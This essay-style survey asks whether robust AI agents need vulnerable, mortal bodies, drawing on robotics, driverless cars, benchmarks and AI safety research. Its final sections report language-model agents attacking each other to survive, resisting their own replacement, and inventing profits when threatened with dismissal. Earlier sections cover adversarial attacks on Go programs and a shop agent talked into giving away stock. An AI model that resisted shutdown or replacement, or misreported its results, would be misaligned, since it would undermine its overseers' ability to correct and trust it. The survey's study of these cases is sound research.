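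A weaker claim is that a robust agent needs a physical body that it must keep in working order. Man and Damasio's proposed soft robots would have such a body, and Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston argue for something similar in *Mortal Computation* (2023). A robust machine whose owners do all its maintenance would be a counterexample.

An even weaker claim is that the body may be simulated, as long as the agent can permanently lose something in the simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues provide a framework for building such agents, although they say only that mortality may make robustness more efficient. An agent that became robust through practice, even though a reset undid its every failure, would count against the claim that permanent loss is necessary.

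The weakest claim is that robust agents don't need a body, only training that counts losses, as in constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps expected losses below a limit. Engineers tend to assume this rather than argue for it. The claim would be false if an agent could handle a kind of loss that its training never counted.

If an agent that could not be harmed became robust, it would refute all three claims about bodies, because living things and self-maintaining robots can also be harmed. A vulnerable body might still help an agent become robust, but it would not be necessary.

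### Practice in many simulated worlds

Policies that work in a simulator often fail on real machines. Real motors respond late, real floors vary, and a policy that has practised in one exact version of the physics may depend on details that are slightly wrong. Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulator's physical settings at random from one episode to the next. If ξ stands for one set of settings and P for the range from which the software draws them, training looks for the policy π that does best on average:

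maximise E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

where G is the return.

*从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how researchers at Tsinghua University, the robotics company Galbot and elsewhere trained a humanoid robot to play tennis. They started with fragments of human strokes and footwork, then used reinforcement learning in simulation to combine them. They varied the ball's air resistance and its coefficient of restitution, which is its speed after a bounce divided by its speed before. The coefficient ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, so a ball dropped from one metre onto a hard floor would rebound to between about 50 and 62 centimetres.

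Suppose one policy returns every ball when the coefficient is within 0.01 of 0.75 and misses all the others, while a second returns 90 per cent of balls at any coefficient from 0.71 to 0.79. Training in a simulator fixed at 0.75 will favour the first policy. If the simulator varies the coefficient evenly across the range, the first policy returns only a quarter of the balls, and training will favour the second. A real ball whose bounce nobody has measured precisely is then similar to the varied balls used in training.

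In August 2026 a humanoid using this system kept up rallies of more than 20 exchanges with human players at a public event in Beijing. Its simulated predecessors had fallen over many times without damage. But as Huxiu points out, engineers still had to decide which quantities to vary and by how much, so their knowledge of physics limited the simulations in which the robot practised. Lehman and colleagues object to this dependence on foresight.

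Randomising a simulation can prepare a robot for some conditions that the simulation did not include. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a hand in simulations whose settings grew more varied as it improved. The real hand could then keep working while it wore a rubber glove, while two of its fingers were tied together, or while somebody prodded it with a toy giraffe. It was still far from reliable, solving only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles.

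### Drones, table tennis and strange kitchens

Drone racing provided an early demonstration that such training could compete with experts. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) described Swift, a small drone that flew itself around a course of seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Training its policy only in the original simulator gave poor results on the real drone. The researchers therefore flew the course, recorded how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

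Swift raced three human champions, who each had a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Four of its ten losses followed collisions with the opponent, and another four followed collisions with a gate. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas the champions could slow down when they had a clear lead.

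The human pilots were also more robust. They could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. A change in lighting could also make Swift fail. This doesn't show that robustness requires a vulnerable body, because crashing the drone could not hurt the pilots. They sat beside the course wearing video headsets and couldn't even feel the drone's acceleration, though a lifetime in a human body may have taught them something about recovering from accidents.

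Robots have since reached a professional level in table tennis. Sony's robot arm Ace won three of its five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including one ranked 26th in the world. Nature Asia notes that Ace reacted quickly to unusual shots, such as balls that bounced off the net.

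Ace's nine cameras stand around the court, so it sees the ball much better than a person does. Ace is still a strong counterexample, because a skilled opponent constantly changes the conditions and looks for weak spots. Geekweek's *Robot ogrywa ludzi w ping-ponga. 10 razy szybszy od mistrzów dyscypliny* reports that Ace's controller learned entirely in simulation. A separate mathematical layer continually works out an escape manoeuvre and takes over if the next move would make the arm hit itself or the table. This layer, which engineers wrote by hand, protects the arm without the pain and fear that help to protect an animal's limbs.

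These skills also do not seem to depend on one particular body. *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (Beijing News, 2026) reports that a Peking University team developed its table tennis software on an arm attached to a rail, then moved it to a humanoid in about ten days. At the same event where the tennis robot appeared, another humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Luo Ping, who led a rival team from the University of Hong Kong, said that Ding's shots varied far more from side to side than those in the system's training, and that the long strides the robot took to reach them surprised him. However, this was a friendly test in which Ding was trying to keep the rally going, and the robots in the competition relied on external motion tracking.

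A humanoid robot called Flash ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, as Enikos' *Νέα «νίκη» για τα ρομπότ* reports. Running a planned course requires speed and endurance more than adaptation, so the record is weak evidence of robustness. Household robots face more varied conditions. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot on cleaning tasks in kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered. After training on data from about 100 other homes, the robot did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test home.

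For ordinary changes in conditions, the claims that robustness requires a body with something to lose are false. These results do not refute the claim about counting losses, because the machines' training counted failures against them. Swift, for example, received a penalty for each simulated crash.

### Recovering from a broken leg

Damage seems a more promising place to look for the benefits of vulnerability, since an agent that nothing can hurt never has to recover. Yet robots have been able to adapt to injuries for two decades. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the layout of its own body:

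1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its software generated several models of a body that could have produced those readings.
3. It chose the next movement to be one on which the models disagreed most, so that the result would eliminate some of them.
4. After 16 movements, it used the best surviving model to invent a way of walking, and then tried it.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's readings no longer matched its model. The robot repeated the procedure, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and developed a new gait to suit it.

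*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues, made recovery from damage much faster by doing most of the computation before the damage occurred. The researchers simulated their six-legged robot only in its intact state and classified its gaits by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground. Five levels per leg gave 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. An evolutionary search found gaits for about 13,000 of these and kept the fastest it found for each.

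If the real robot slowed down, it consulted this map. For each gait x, the software kept an estimate of its speed on the damaged body, μ(x), and of the uncertainty in that estimate, σ(x). It tried the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. After each trial it revised its estimates for similar gaits too. If a gait that leaned on the left front leg turned out badly, for instance, others that relied on that leg became less attractive. It stopped once it had found a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the best it could expect from any other. The robot usually found a way to walk in under two minutes, even with a missing leg.

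The robot had no advance information about which injuries to expect, and none occurred in the simulation. Its training therefore never scored the loss of a leg, which is a problem even for the claim that training must score the losses an agent will face. The robot did need a measure of its current speed and many different gaits to choose from. This diversity resembles Lehman and colleagues' account of evolution, in which many lineages try different ways of surviving, except that one robot held all the gaits and lost only a few seconds when it tried a bad one.

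Later controllers adapt without a deliberate search. In *RMA* (2021), Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu and colleagues first trained a simulated four-legged robot with direct information about its load, motor strength and ground friction, then trained a second network to estimate the effect of these hidden quantities from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, this network's estimate changed within a fraction of a second when the legs didn't move as expected, and the controller compensated.

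*LocoFormer* (2025), by Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, trained one controller on a huge variety of randomly generated bodies with legs or wheels, and gave it a memory that carried over between episodes. The controller could operate robots that had not appeared in training and cope with motor failures. In extreme cases it fell in early attempts and used those falls to do better in later ones. A fall thus had a lasting effect on the controller's behaviour but did no lasting harm to the simulated body. A designer can restore the body and keep the memory, so a reset does not have to remove all consequences, though defenders of vulnerability often treat it as if it does.

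These robots had vulnerable bodies, as the damage to them shows, but they did not have to look after themselves. The researchers did the repairs, and a robot that failed to walk again would have come to no further harm. The robots' methods of adapting to damage also have limits. A six-legged robot that loses the camera it uses to measure its speed can no longer determine which gait works, however many gaits it has stored.

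### Years of work among people

Driverless cars are a better test of long operation in public than any sporting event. The best safety figures are for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used that mileage in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers.

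| Compiled by | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, in 2021–2024 | Human drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | Average human crash rate, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes; 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

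Waymo's figure for the most serious crashes means it had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. In an independent analysis, IIHS found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS also had to judge which minor incidents in the official records a human driver would have reported, because companies must report scrapes that most drivers do not.

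The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the figures do not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out motorways, and the cities in the data have no significant snow. Still, the cars drive tens of millions of miles a year among unpredictable people, which is a severe test, and it would be hard to argue that they are brittle in that setting.

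A Waymo car can be wrecked, but it doesn't have to maintain itself. People clean, charge and repair it, and staff can advise it remotely when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Machines with good support can therefore operate for a long time without maintaining their own bodies. Whether a machine that has to work for years beyond anyone's reach could do the same is still an open question.

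Unusual events are harder to judge from averages. Lehman and colleagues mention a car that is confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer, which would hardly trouble a person. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of them, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came at once that the replies fell behind, and cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. This was a failure of robustness whether or not anyone was hurt, and it arose because every car had the same cautious policy and relied on the same staff.

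Lehman and colleagues gave the example of a driver that moves between America and Britain without further training. The British company Wayve has made progress on this. It reported in 2025 that its software, which had learned mostly on British roads, needed about 500 hours of American driving data to perform as well in the United States. That is very little by industry standards, but it is still further training.

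### Unfamiliar games without a body

The clearest evidence about agents with no body of their own comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to find out what its few actions do and what counts as winning. Ten people attempted each game without having seen it before, and at least two of them finished it.

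The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person used as a standard completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the level earns roughly

(h / a)²

An agent scores 25 per cent if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 1 per cent if it takes ten times as many. It scores nothing for an unfinished level, and later levels count for more.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With that harness and at its highest reasoning setting,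 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

Memory had already made a large difference to an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. As with the robots that remembered their falls, part of the model's apparent inability to adapt came from losing track of earlier attempts.

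Enactivists argue that an agent needs something at stake to pick out what is relevant. These results bear on that argument because a model facing one of these games must discover for itself which objects matter and what the goal is. Astra did this by writing compact rules for each game and planning with them, with no body to guide its attention. The three claims that require a body therefore fail for this kind of novelty, unless their defenders reply that the model got its sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training data.

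The games are much more forgiving than the real world, however. They wait while the player thinks. The same action in the same state always produces the same result, and some games even have an Undo button. The foundation deliberately folded all risk, including "death" in a game, into the count of actions, so a fatal mistake only adds the moves needed to recover. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but not that it would be careful with something irreplaceable, withstand an attacker or keep working for a year. The foundation also warned that developers could train models on imitations of the games, which would make the real ones less novel. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

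### Strong programs that lose to weak players

The best evidence that a highly skilled agent with nothing to lose can still have a serious weakness comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and earned points only for beating it. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

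The attacker's main strategy was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the stones, a mistake that a decent amateur would not make. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The second defence repeatedly trained a program against new attackers, and the third replaced the usual neural network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. One new attacker won 91 per cent of its games against the version of KataGo trained on the added positions. Most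 of the effective new attacks were variations on the same ring.

This is good evidence that penalizing losses is not enough to make an agent robust. KataGo's training had scored every defeat in millions of games, but the program learned by playing itself. Because neither side built such traps, it had hardly ever lost that way. Even a much larger penalty for losing would not have added those games to its training.

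The Go trap is not much evidence that robust agents need vulnerable bodies, because the amateurs who see through it don't risk their lives at Go. Animals whose lives are at stake can also still be fooled by a specialised attacker. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size after it has thrown their eggs out of the nest. Over many generations, some host species have evolved better defences and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like their hosts' eggs, much as the Go researchers alternated between defence and attack.

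### A shop and a vacuum cleaner

Language models that run real businesses meet less skilful attackers, mostly customers who want a discount. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which built the simulated vending machine, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, and the shop lost money. The model found suppliers for unusual products, but it also invented a payment account, sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

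Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures made the business mostly profitable. One procedure required the model to check prices and delivery times before promising a customer anything. Anthropic's staff could still talk it into bad ideas, and when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console. The shop could lose money both before and after these changes, and it improved because the model was more capable and followed stricter procedures. The model was still too ready to believe and please people.

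A robot body did not by itself make language models more practical either. Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025) had several models control a robot vacuum cleaner to do household tasks such as finding and delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 per cent. In one trial, when the battery was running low and the robot could not dock with its charger, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of melodramatic text about its situation.

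Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the scores don't describe current ones. The battery episode is still instructive because the machine had a real need and its controller had information about that need, but no way to turn the information into a useful action. David Kirsh identified the same gap in animals that know they are hungry but not where to look for food.

### Who pays when a machine fails

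The successful machines still became reliable through failures that mattered to someone. An animal that makes a mistake suffers the injury itself, and usually only that animal learns from it. When an artificial agent makes a mistake, a passenger or passer-by may suffer the injury, a company pays for it, and every copy of the program can learn from it.

A fleet of cars that shares its experience can learn from events too rare for most individual drivers to meet. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in every ten million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles and has about a 7.5 per cent chance of ever meeting it. At the same rate, Waymo's cars would have met it about 22 times by March 2026. After the first occasion, engineers could have recreated it in simulation and changed the software in every car, so the second car to meet it would already have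 had the lesson without learning it through its own body.

Selection among models and companies partly fills the role that death has in evolution. Lehman and colleagues note that market competition and science, like evolution, generate different approaches and discard those that fail. The robotaxi company Cruise is an example. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in 2024. IIHS mentions a milder form of this pressure, the business risk to a company of not reporting its crashes.

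The Cruise vehicle was barely damaged, so even a strong drive to protect its own body would have given it little reason to stop. The company had a great deal to lose, but only because regulators, courts and customers could penalize it. Such penalties work as long as somebody notices the harm and can attribute it to the machine. Developers may never face consequences for harm to people who cannot complain, or for harm that appears only years later.

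The arrangement also changes what counts as an irreversible loss. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it, so smashing a jar is harder to reverse than taking off its lid. They regard a terminal state as relative to the agent, because others may be able to restore an agent that cannot restore itself. A driverless car in pieces cannot recover, but the crash is a small setback if the agent is the policy that thousands of cars share. Whether such an agent is mortal therefore depends on whether we define it as the single car or the shared policy.

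People can even repair a machine from very far away. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, began to send meaningless data in late 2023 because a memory chip had failed. Engineers on Earth moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, although each message took more than 22 hours to reach the probe. Voyager could not have repaired itself, and it has lasted this long largely because people cared about it. A machine that had to react faster than messages could reach it would need to be better at repairing itself.

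### Mortal and immortal computation

Engineers can copy a policy from one car to another because digital computers separate software from hardware. Geoffrey Hinton calls this immortal computation in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). If one computer breaks, another can run a copy of its program, including everything the program has learned.

Requiring every chip to carry out the same instructions in exactly the same way uses extra energy. Hinton considers what would happen if engineers dropped that requirement. An analogue chip can multiply two numbers by applying a voltage across a component, because the current equals the voltage times the component's conductance. This takes very little power, but no two chips behave quite alike. A network would have to learn to use the quirks of its own chip, and its learned settings would be of no use on any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation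 because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

A mortal network could still teach another by showing it examples of its answers, as people do, but this passes on much less than direct copying does. Thousands of digital copies can each learn from different data and then combine the changes in their settings. Hinton concluded in his lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023) that this probably gives digital intelligence the advantage over biological intelligence where energy is cheap. He accepts mortality as a way to save power and does not present it as a source of better judgement.

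Ororbia and Friston adopt his term but give mortality a far more positive role. They describe a mortal computer as a system whose processing cannot be separated from the physical structure that carries it out, and which must act to keep that structure within viable limits. Building on the free energy principle, they divide adaptation into three processes that run at different speeds. The system infers what is happening from moment to moment, learns over its lifetime, and changes through selection over generations. These processes affect one another, and all of them help the system persist. Ororbia and Friston hope this framework will guide the design of brain-like chips and of machines that incorporate living tissue.

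The strongest practical point in *Mortal Computation* is that a network that has learned to use the peculiarities of one chip must keep learning as the chip ages, so it might adjust to damage that would stop an ordinary program. But the paper is a theoretical review, and it contains no experiment showing that a mortal computer is more robust than an immortal one. It also doesn't settle how much of the benefit would come from continued learning, which a digital machine can also do.

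An experiment from the 1990s suggests that close dependence on hardware can make a system more fragile. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit used very few components, and some of them mattered even though no wire connected them to the rest, apparently because they affected their neighbours through physical side effects. The circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. Further evolution soon adapted it to its new position, but an ordinary digital circuit would not have needed to adapt.

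## The risks of giving machines a stake in their own survival

Mortality might make a machine safer to live with, even if it didn't make the machine more robust. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope it will for robots used in eldercare, disaster response and space missions, and they expect three kinds of good behaviour from machines that can die.

Proponents of mortal machines expect them to be cautious. An agent that has learned from experience that some losses are permanent should avoid drastic actions, including gambles that offer a high reward but cannot be undone. Because this caution would come from the agent's own motives, it might hold in situations that no designer had foreseen. Proponents also expect mortal machines to be easier to understand. People can often guess what a hungry or injured creature will do next, whereas a machine that has never faced such problems might develop motives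 that nobody recognises. Finally, a mortal agent in a shared world depends on others, so it should learn to protect them.

The caution would mainly protect the agent's own future. A household robot could throw away the only photographs of somebody's grandmother without losing any of its own options. The same caution gives the agent a strong reason to avoid deletion. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' framework, a terminal state is infinitely irreversible, so an agent that ranked outcomes this way would accept almost any recoverable loss to avoid one. A temporary shutdown could count as non-terminal only if the agent expected somebody to switch it on again. An agent whose motives are easy to understand can still be dangerous, as a cornered rat is.

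Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. This reply depends on their argument that vulnerable agents would care about people.

### From dependence to care

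Other agents affect which futures an agent can reach, because they can share food and information with it or get in its way. An agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time therefore has a reason to keep useful partners functioning. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent controls its own body imperfectly, so it can't use control to define a sharp boundary around itself. It may begin to treat another agent as part of itself if that agent behaves reliably and coordinates well with it.

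An agent that values others only for their usefulness to it has a reason to help them only when helping benefits it. For example, if a rescue uses 2 units of energy and the agent cares only about its own future supply, it has a reason to carry out the rescue only if it expects to gain more than 2 units as a result.

| Partner in danger | Future benefit after a rescue | Future benefit without one | Net gain from the rescue |
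|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and irreplaceable | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Strong but replaceable | 10 | 9, from a replacement | −1 |
| Rival for the same food | −3 | 0 | −5 |

Only the strong, irreplaceable partner gets help. Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that this calculation covers too short a period. They think treating others as rivals often rules out possibilities that cooperation would have created. A weak partner with a 5 per cent chance of later being worth 100 units would be worth rescuing, because that chance adds 5 units to the expected benefit.

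This answer works for a child or an injured colleague, but not for a man of ninety in the last weeks of his life, whom an eldercare robot might well have to care for. The argument about the self hardly helps him either, because if dementia makes his behaviour unpredictable, the robot has less reason to treat him as part of itself just when he needs the most care. People do look after the helpless, but kinship helps explain why they evolved the feelings that lead them to do so, and a robot has no kin. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave the question of how their agents would behave in competition to future work.

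In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more. The agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied futures, and its designers had included the pet's states among those it was rewarded for varying. Helping the pet therefore increased the agent's own reward.

### When a partner's hunger counts as one's own

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs would feed a hungry partner. They took the idea from experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and the other can only wait. At each step the first agent either eats, restoring its own energy, or passes the food, restoring its partner's. Energy is either high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10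 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

The researchers trained the agent with food under four conditions:

- It pursued only its own needs.
- It could also observe its partner's energy level.
- It could not observe that level, but half of its partner's drive counted as its own.
- It could observe the level, and half of its partner's drive counted as its own.

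Under the first two conditions, the agent did not learn to keep its partner fed, and episodes stayed short. Under the other two, both agents usually lasted a long time. The coupled agent that could not observe its partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The one that could observe its partner learned to pass food when the partner was low.

The numbers in the experiment show why observation was not enough. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the agent's own energy is high and its partner's is low. Its expected drive after the next step is then:

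| What the agent's drive includes | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own need | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own need and half of its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An uncoupled agent does better to eat even when it is full, because passing the food leaves it with a 10 per cent risk of hunger. A coupled agent, looking one step ahead, does better to pass the food whenever the weight on its partner's drive is above 0.1, and Yoshida and Man chose 0.5. With a weight of 0.05, the same agent would do better to let its partner starve, so whether it feeds its partner depends on a number the designers set.

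The experiment is not quite a fair test of the idea that dependence produces care. The agent with food did depend on its partner, because the partner's starvation ended the episode for both. But its reward was the reduction in its drive, so a full agent got no reward for staying full, whether it lasted 20 steps or 2,000. The end of the episode was therefore another failure that carried no penalty. An agent that tried to live as long as possible might have learned to feed its partner without any coupling, at least while its own life depended on the partner.

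Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares and could not observe its partner's energy directly. A fixed network turned each agent's energy level into five numbers, which served as a crude facial expression. The agent learned to read its own expressions and then used this skill to read its partner's. Pairs survived for an average of 356 steps when the agent only observed the expressions, 2,147 when it was coupled to the need it inferred from them, and 2,625 when it did both. The last two results varied too much to tell apart reliably.

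This worked because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. People and robots don't express their needs in the same way, and a person in pain may smile. Tying a robot's drive to its estimate of a person's need also means the robot could reduce the drive without meeting the need. A robot nurse, for example, could sedate a patient until he looked calm, without treating whatever was wrong.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the finding that observing a partner's needs was not enough to produce care, and they accept that extending an agent's needs to include its partner's appears to help care emerge. But the agent does not have to be vulnerable itself to help its partner. If the designers removed its own hunger and kept only its concern for its partner's hunger, it would have no reason to keep the food for itself.

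### Survival as a means to an end

Critics of a built-in survival drive argue that almost any other goal will already give an agent a reason to survive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent cannot pursue its goal once it stops running, so a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels will avoid driving into a canal even if it has no fear of death. Omohundro expected AIs to have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their designers explicitly prevented it.

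Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a related idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose one action switches an agent off for good and another leads to a room with three doors, each opening onto a different final outcome. If we draw the values of all four outcomes, including shutdown, at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best. The best plan therefore avoids shutdown for three-quarters of the possible goals, or for 99 per cent of them if there are 99 doors. The mathematics describes perfect plans for randomly chosen goals, and training produces neither, so it doesn't show how often real systems will resist shutdown.

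A robot that values only its task has reason to survive only when its survival serves that task, but a built-in survival drive applies regardless. Suppose a robot makes 10 deliveries a day and its owner wants to replace it with one that makes 12. If the robot values only deliveries, it should favor the replacement. If its designer also made its survival worth 3 deliveries a day, it should resist, because staying in service would be worth 13 to it and replacement only 12. The drive would add little to its caution near a canal, because a robot that values deliveries already has reason to avoid falling in.

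A robot that values only deliveries can still be dangerous. If its owner wanted it to stop delivering parcels and guard the warehouse, it would have a reason to resist, because nobody would then pursue its old goal. A survival drive would not remove that reason, and it would also give the robot a reason to resist being shut down even when something else could make the deliveries.

### Whether selection would make machines selfish

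Self-preservation might also arise through competition. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that companies will end up selecting for selfish AI systems, because systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that this process meets a minimal definition of natural selection but deny that selfishness follows.

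Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the breeding of dogs. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people decided which dogs would reproduce, and often killed the ones that attacked them. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to copy and improve. Competition need not undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators penalise crashes. They do not claim that domesticated systems are always safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

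A system that understood how developers were choosing among systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so hiding its selfishness cannot explain where it came from. However, they set aside Omohundro's argument, which offers one explanation of its origin. They agree that AI systems that escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources could evolve dangerous drives, much as domestic animals can go feral.

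A built-in survival drive would weaken the reassurance drawn from domestication. Domestication keeps selfishness in check only if breeders do not want it, but a designer of self-protecting machines would select for something close to it. If the machines could also reproduce without supervision, they would have both the survival drive and the independence of feral animals.

### Survival behaviour in language-model agents

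Some language-model agents have already interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, although they have no bodies to protect. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a drive to survive or confusion over conflicting instructions.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that compete for food. The agents used energy at every step and died if they ran out. They could share energy or kill one another to take it. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

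In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food in the world. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials.

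Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence may show that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as plausible that they did not. The sentence did not change how much energy the agent had or what would happen when it ran out, just as calling a famine a game would not make an animal less hungry. But such a sentence could easily change how a language model continues a story.

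In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models did so every time when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, three of those seven complied only a third of the time, while three others still complied every time. The refusals are ambiguous, because a model might reasonably conclude that a dead agent cannot bring back treasure. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, but leave open whether the result is a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

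*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) more firmly supports the view that models imitate human writing about survival, and so can sound as if they want to live without wanting anything. Extended prompts led 10 of 12 models to use more self-preservation language, which the paper attributes to how often people write about fear, pleading and survival.

Other researchers have looked for self-preservation in models' choices instead of their language. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave each model test results for an installed AI system and its proposed replacement, which always had the better average score. They presented the same results twice, telling the model once that it was the installed system and once that it was the replacement. A model showed bias if it rejected the upgrade in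 the first role and recommended it in the second. Most of the 23 models did so in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this bias in only 3.5 per cent of scenarios. But in a separate test it also agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results, so its low score may reflect deference as much as good judgement. The bias depended on how the researchers described the replacement. When they called it a fine-tuned version of the installed system, the rate for one reasoning model fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent.

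A model in this test defends a role that the prompt has just assigned to it, and its choice of system has no effect on the model itself. The inconsistency may therefore come from a tendency to argue for its assigned side. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices, not motives.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, gave four models tools to manage a company's accounts and warned them that they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four reported the profitable years correctly. In the third year of losses, three models each invented a profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The models had nothing to hide in the profitable years, so comparing those years with the bad ones cannot separate the effect of the threat from a general reluctance to report bad news.

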